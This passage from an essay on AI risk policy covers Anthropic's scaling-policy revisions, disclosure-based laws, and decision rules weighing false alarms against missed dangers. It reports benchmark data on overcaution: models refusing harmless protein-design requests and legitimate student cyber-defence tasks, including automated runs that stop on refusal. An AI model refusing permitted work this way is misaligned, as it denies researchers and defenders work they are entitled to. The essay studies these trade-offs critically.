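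Other critics were more concerned about the broken promise. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the early warning but argued that people had relied on the old commitments when deciding whether to support the company. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said he had never believed in the policy.

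These criticisms are compatible with Anthropic's reasons. Even if a promise was a mistake, people who relied on it can fairly trust the next one less. That matters for a safety case because outsiders who can't see the evidence have to take much of the case on trust.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, but none of the revisions restored the affirmative case. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research again.

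Under version 3.4, a model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold can also be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' worth in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, they would have to improve 81-fold. It need only be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, but progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues. Automation that only keeps progress from slowing doesn't count.

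On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

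The August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The calculated factor was so close to two that measurement alone could hardly have settled the question. By acting on a forecast, Anthropic avoided waiting for proof that would arrive only after the faster research had happened. But it has not made some of its forecasts public, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

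The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid when candour has milder consequences for it. Progress in AI could also explain the declaration, since the models of November were much more capable than those of February. Anthropic does still take on an obligation when it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold. If the public version of a Risk Report covering that model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full report and publish an assessment.

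Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. This pause covers general release, not all development, and it's too early to tell whether it will meet those conditions. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but without a promise nobody can hold it to pausing.

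### What the law asks for

A law can require a developer to disclose its assessment of a model's risk, or to show that the risk is acceptable. If the law requires only disclosure, the developer can publish a worrying assessment and still release the model. Someone else then has to notice the problem and find a way to act on it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Anthropic says they require developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on those risks, according to Williams and Freund. The EU Code goes further by allowing signatories to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

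| Source of the duty | What the developer must do | Who first judges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and report on risks every quarter | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Publish a framework | The developer |
| EU Code | Explain why the risks are acceptable before putting a model on the market | The developer, using criteria it set in advance |
| Anthropic's own promises | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
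| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Make a strong argument that catastrophe won't follow | Ideally, a third party |

The EU Code puts the burden of proof on the developer but lets the developer choose much of the standard of proof. This is stricter than requiring only disclosure, because a company that reports an unacceptable risk and goes ahead anyway has broken its commitment.

Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded inside AI companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could address the collective action problem that Anthropic cited as a reason for weakening its own policy. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that, by its own reasoning, the company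 should push harder for regulation.

### Unreasonable confidence

A developer can accept the burden of proof and still claim to know more than it does. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism of five company frameworks, the newest from March 2025. They wrote the paper for MIRI, but the views are their own.

Collman and colleagues take sentences from the frameworks and add the words they think are missing. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", where they would write "we assess to pose". A dangerous model that passes the tests gets no extra safeguards, and the frameworks made little or no allowance for this. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a false alarm, but gave it no way to detect a dangerous model that the tests had missed. The company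 could therefore question alarming results more closely than reassuring ones, although treating results as a lower bound on capability calls for the opposite.

The frameworks also mainly covered dangers the companies could already describe. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small.

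Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rates of false alarms and misses, and the risk they are willing to accept. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop. An AI company's estimate would be much closer to a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this because, as with safety margins, critics could challenge a published number.

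Anthropic's Risk Reports answer part of this criticism. They assess overall risk, list their own limitations and defend the choice of threats. But the main claims in the August report use phrases such as "very unlikely", which may mean 1 in 20 to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another. That difference could determine whether a risk of global catastrophe is worth taking.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

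Other people object that a shifted burden of proof would be impossible to meet. Nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe, they say, so a rule that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt amounts to a ban, and those who want a ban should say so. A weaker rule might produce thousands of pages of paperwork that only the largest companies can afford, or proof of something irrelevant, such as that a model never uses a certain insult. The rule could also be circular if researchers have to build advanced models to learn how to make them safe.

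This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but a developer can carry the burden of proof under a lower standard. Drug regulators require certain kinds of trials and then judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, without asking for proof that a drug will never hurt anyone. The trials also start small, which is one way out of the circle. A developer could likewise build a more capable model under tight restrictions, study it, and loosen the restrictions as the evidence improves. This works only if the restrictions would hold against a model that turned out to be dangerous.

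For a model that is far from any dangerous ability, the argument from inability is easy to make and probably sufficient. For the most capable models, perhaps no developer can meet a reasonable standard, and the rule would then stop them until safety research caught up. Collman and colleagues accept that consequence. They don't expect AI companies to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, and they think a company that can't justify the risk should stop.

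## The costs of false alarms and of missed dangers

If a company holds back a model that would never have hurt anyone, people lose the benefits of using it, but they may lose far more if the company releases a dangerous one. How sure a company should be before it withholds or releases a model depends on how those losses compare.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let *F* be the loss from putting safeguards on a model that doesn't need them (a false alarm). Let *M* be the loss from leaving safeguards off a model that does need them (a miss), which is the harm they would have prevented minus the loss from using them.

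Applying the safeguards wastes *F* if the model is safe, which comes to (1 − *p*) × *F* on average. Leaving them off loses *M* if the model is dangerous, or *p* × *M* on average. Safeguards are therefore worth applying when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, a company should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of danger reaches 1%. Any threshold therefore implies a weighting of the two mistakes. A regulator that blocks a model only when the probability of danger is above 90% is in effect treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss.

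*Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when an automated system should hand over a decision instead of acting, traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. The paper calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If a company gives a model access to hospital systems, the model's mistakes become more harmful, and the company should be able to lower the threshold without building a new test.

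### An invented example

Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. A test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the rest:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 190 |
| No alarm | 5 | 760 |

Of the 235 alarms, 190 (81%) are false. The test can still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to 19%. Acting on the alarms does less harm than ignoring them when 45 × *M* is more than 190 × *F*, which means a miss must be more than about 4.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

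A clean result lowers the probability to about 0.65%. Safeguards are still worth applying if 5 × *M* is more than 760 × *F*, so the company should apply them whatever the result if a miss is more than 152 times as bad as a false alarm. The test affects the decision only when *M*/*F* is between 4.2 and 152.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) finds a similar pattern for AI regulation. When the expected costs are lopsided enough, a regulator should block or allow a technology without waiting for better evidence. When they are less lopsided, it should wait and monitor. If there is no scientific way to tell dangerous technologies from safe ones, waiting is never the right choice. In the invented example, a useless test would leave only the starting estimate of 5%, and safeguards would be worthwhile whenever a miss cost more than 19 times as much as a false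 alarm.

Whether to act on an alarm depends as much on the share of models that are dangerous as on the harm from false alarms and misses. If only 1 in 10,000 models were dangerous, acting on an alarm from the same test would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 2,200 times as much harm as a false alarm. Nobody knows the real share for catastrophic dangers.

### A stricter cut-off or a better test

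Many tests produce a score, and the developer chooses the score that sets off the alarm. With a stricter cut-off, the same test catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. A better test separates the two groups more clearly, so it can reduce both kinds of mistake. Here are two ways to change the invented test so that it catches 98% of dangerous models:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if *M* = 20*F* | Total cost if *M* = 100*F* |
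|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 5 | 190 | 290*F* | 690*F* |
| Stricter cut-off | 1 | 475 | 495*F* | 575*F* |
| Better test | 1 | 95 | 115*F* | 195*F* |

The stricter cut-off catches four more dangerous models and adds 285 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than about 71 times as harmful as a false alarm. The better test is preferable at any ratio, leaving aside the cost of building it, which can be high. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the example of animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Using more animals would reduce both kinds of mistake, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

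A real change in how models refuse requests looks very much like a stricter cut-off. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions. The task stayed the same, but the protein came from a harmless human source, a serious pathogen, or a toxin or pathogen under the tightest controls ("dual-use"). In May, they gave the prompts to 19 models, five times each. Three of the results were:

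| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about harmless proteins. No prompt went from usually refused to usually answered. The extra refusals brought no measurable benefit, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Both models also refused every time on a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts.

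There may have been a benefit that these prompts couldn't reveal, because they were plain requests and a real attacker would probably disguise theirs. The dual-use prompts also described legitimate research, so some refusals that look like successes may be false alarms too. Grok had the largest difference between the two rates, but that measure weights both kinds of mistake equally. A developer who thought misses were far worse than false alarms might still prefer Opus 4.6, although Grok also refused the openly harmful prompts every time.

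### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher of science Rudner (1953) compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Nobody can verify either claim completely, but we should demand much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug because a mistake could kill someone.

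Rudner concluded that scientists can't avoid value judgements. To accept a claim, they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

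Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim. Douglas argues that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven experts who examined them in 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote. Dioxins will look safer if a pathologist classes every doubtful growth as harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist classes every one as cancer. AI testers face a similar choice when they decide whether a half-finished attack counts as a success.

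### Caution in the estimate or in the decision

A developer can be cautious when it estimates the danger or when it decides what to do about it. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, thinks caution belongs only in the decision. On this view, analysts should make their estimates as accurate as they can and explain how uncertain they are, so that decision-makers can weigh the downsides of each option openly.

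One of his reasons is that the harm from a mistake depends on how people use the estimate. Overestimating a flood risk does more harm if the government resettles a town than if it improves the evacuation plan, so an analyst can't adjust a single estimate to suit both responses.

Rudner argued that just reporting a probability takes the same kind of judgement, because a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that it is 10%. MacGillivray answers that analysts can also report how confident they are in the number and show how it changes under different assumptions. This seems right for most test results. For example, OpenAI published Astra's biology scores both with and without its adjustment for refusals, so readers can choose between them. But someone still has to decide when to stop testing, and they can't wait for a separate analysis of every option.

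Cautious estimates can compound without anyone noticing. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, criticised US agencies for using high estimates at each step of their cancer risk assessments. If a risk is the product of five factors and analysts double each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high.

A company can also build caution into the decision. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability reaches 1%. If it applies that threshold to an estimate that is 32 times too high, it will act when the true probability is only about 0.03%. It is then treating a miss as about 3,200 times as bad as a false alarm, though nobody chose that ratio.

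Overstating some risks more than others can also put them in the wrong order. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards A, the more harmful substance. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend averaging the possible values of a risk, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000.

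However, raising an estimate can make it more accurate. If better tools usually add 10 points to a model's score, adding 10 points corrects the estimate. Adding 20 because missing a danger would be terrible is caution, which belongs in the threshold. Reading a capability score as a lower bound is good estimation when testers usually fail to bring out a model's full ability. Counting every refusal as a correct answer, as OpenAI did for Astra, is caution, because Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong.

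Companies can easily make several prudent-looking adjustments for the same doubt when only one is needed. For example, a developer might raise a score to allow for weak elicitation, include weak elicitation again in the safety margin, and then treat the model as over the threshold for the same reason.

### What false alarms cost

Safeguards block some people whose work makes others safer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack).

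The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the problem of false alarms remains, because attackers and defenders still ask about the same techniques. A defender whose employer allows only certain models also has fewer alternatives after a refusal than a criminal, who can use a model without safeguards.

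Refusals are more disruptive when a model is working through a long task on its own. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an automated process may stop. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of automated protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task would stop. OpenAI didn't say how often it expected such interruptions.

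In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones, which reflects better judgement and not just a stricter cut-off. But OpenAI ran these tests without the filters and monitors that surround the released model, so the results don't count work that those safeguards interrupt.

Safeguards also use computing power and time. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever a customer has it use tools, which the company says has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI lost time to training pauses over the summer. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 would probably be delayed as well.

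A delay is a false alarm only if the model would have been safe without it. Astra turned out to be Critical for cybersecurity, so the stricter controls in August were justified for that model. Most delays are harder to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened without them.

Repeated false alarms may also make people trust a test less. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that officials who know that risk estimates are inflated will start to discount them, and may rely more on short-term politics. They argue this from incentives and don't measure it. In the invented example, the test catches 98% of dangerous models with the stricter cut-off. If staff grow tired of false alarms and ignore half of all alarms at random, they will act on only 49% of the dangerous models, compared with the 90% they would have caught by acting on every alarm from the original test.

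OpenAI's internal monitor can page staff, who can then stop a task. If each of Astra's roughly 630 serious flags per million coding tasks paged someone, the company would need enough staff to take every flag seriously throughout the day.

### What a miss costs, and who pays

The harm from a miss is much harder to measure. As a rough illustration, if a miss would cost $200 billion, which OpenAI would count as severe harm, and an unnecessary delay would cost $200 million, the miss is 1,000 times as costly. The company should then delay if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 0.1%. In the invented example, where 5% of models are dangerous, that threshold would justify a delay even after a clean test. If only 1 in 10,000 models were dangerous, an alarm would not be enough to justify one.

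Measuring a mistake in money also leaves out whether people can undo it. A company can remove an unnecessary filter in a day, but it can't undo a death or the theft of model weights. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the costs of acting early, for instance by requiring more safeguards after worrying interim tests, are often linear and additive, so ten unnecessary filters cost about ten times as much as one. The damage from something that spreads, such as a virus, can grow much faster.

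The company that makes the decision bears only part of the harm from either mistake. It loses sales when it delays a safe model, and its customers lose the use of it. If a dangerous model causes a disaster, most of the victims may be people who never used it. Suppose a miss does society 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the company bears half the harm of a false alarm but only 1% of the harm of a miss. Society would be better off if the company acted once the probability that the model is dangerous reached about 1%, but the company would be better off waiting until it reached 33%. This adds to any incentive the company has not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

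Regulators can lean the other way. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves, relative to the harm from keeping useful drugs off the market. It does so partly to avoid blame. Patients harmed by an approved drug can blame the approval, but patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug may never find out. An AI regulator could easily develop the same bias.

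### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties apply the precautionary principle to dangers of this kind, though the principle has more than twenty definitions. A weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The decision rule is consistent with this version because it never requires certainty.

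A strong version of the precautionary principle, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists and others, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this version "leads in no directions at all", because precautions carry risks too. Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws keeps it from some attackers, but also leaves flaws unrepaired for others to find. Read literally, the strong principle forbids both releasing the model and holding it back. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the losses from a new technology more than the benefits they would miss without it.

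The decision rule avoids this problem by counting both mistakes, as long as *F* includes more than money. MacGillivray complains that writers on inductive risk often describe a false alarm as harming industry and a miss as harming everyone. If a filter delays a vaccine by a month, *F* should include the people who fall ill in that month.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) limits the strong principle to harm that is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. This narrower version would leave most AI safeguards to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, the threshold *F* / (*F* + *M*) falls to zero, and action is required on even the slightest possibility of ruin. Sunstein's objection then applies again, because a precaution might also have a tiny chance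 of contributing to ruin, for instance by leaving the field to a more reckless developer. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss avoids this problem and can still justify acting on a very small probability.

### Cheap safeguards and a halt

The evidence needed for a filter is much weaker than the evidence needed to stop a project, because *F* is different for each safeguard. In this invented example, a miss costs 1,000 units and each measure would prevent it completely:

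| Measure | Cost if the model is safe | Apply it when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1 | 0.1% |
| Advanced features for approved users only | 20 | 2% |
| Abandoning the model | 300 | 23% |

At a probability of 5%, the company should monitor the model and restrict access, but not abandon it. A single threshold for every safeguard would be too high for monitoring or too low for a halt.

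In practice, safeguards work only partly, and having cheap ones in place affects whether expensive ones are worthwhile. If monitoring and access limits already prevent 90% of the loss from a missed danger, abandoning the model would prevent only the remaining 100 units of loss, and the company should abandon it only if the probability that it is dangerous is above 75%. But if a missed danger would cause a loss of 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the remaining loss is 10,000 units and the threshold drops to about 3%. A company that relies on cheap safeguards against a catastrophe therefore needs good evidence that they work.

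A halt can also be temporary. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) suggests that regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent harm later when the harm may be irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. A short pause is one way for an AI company to get such an option, because the company can still release the model afterwards.

The model discussed earlier has a 5% chance of being dangerous and a possible loss of 1,000 units. If it has no other safeguards, releasing it loses 50 units on average, and abandoning it wastes 285. If a month's pause loses 10 units and tests in that month would show whether the model is dangerous, pausing is by far the best choice. OpenAI's testers needed only 25 days to determine whether Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. Laboratory studies in biology are much slower, so a pause there might last until it lost as much as abandoning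 the model would.
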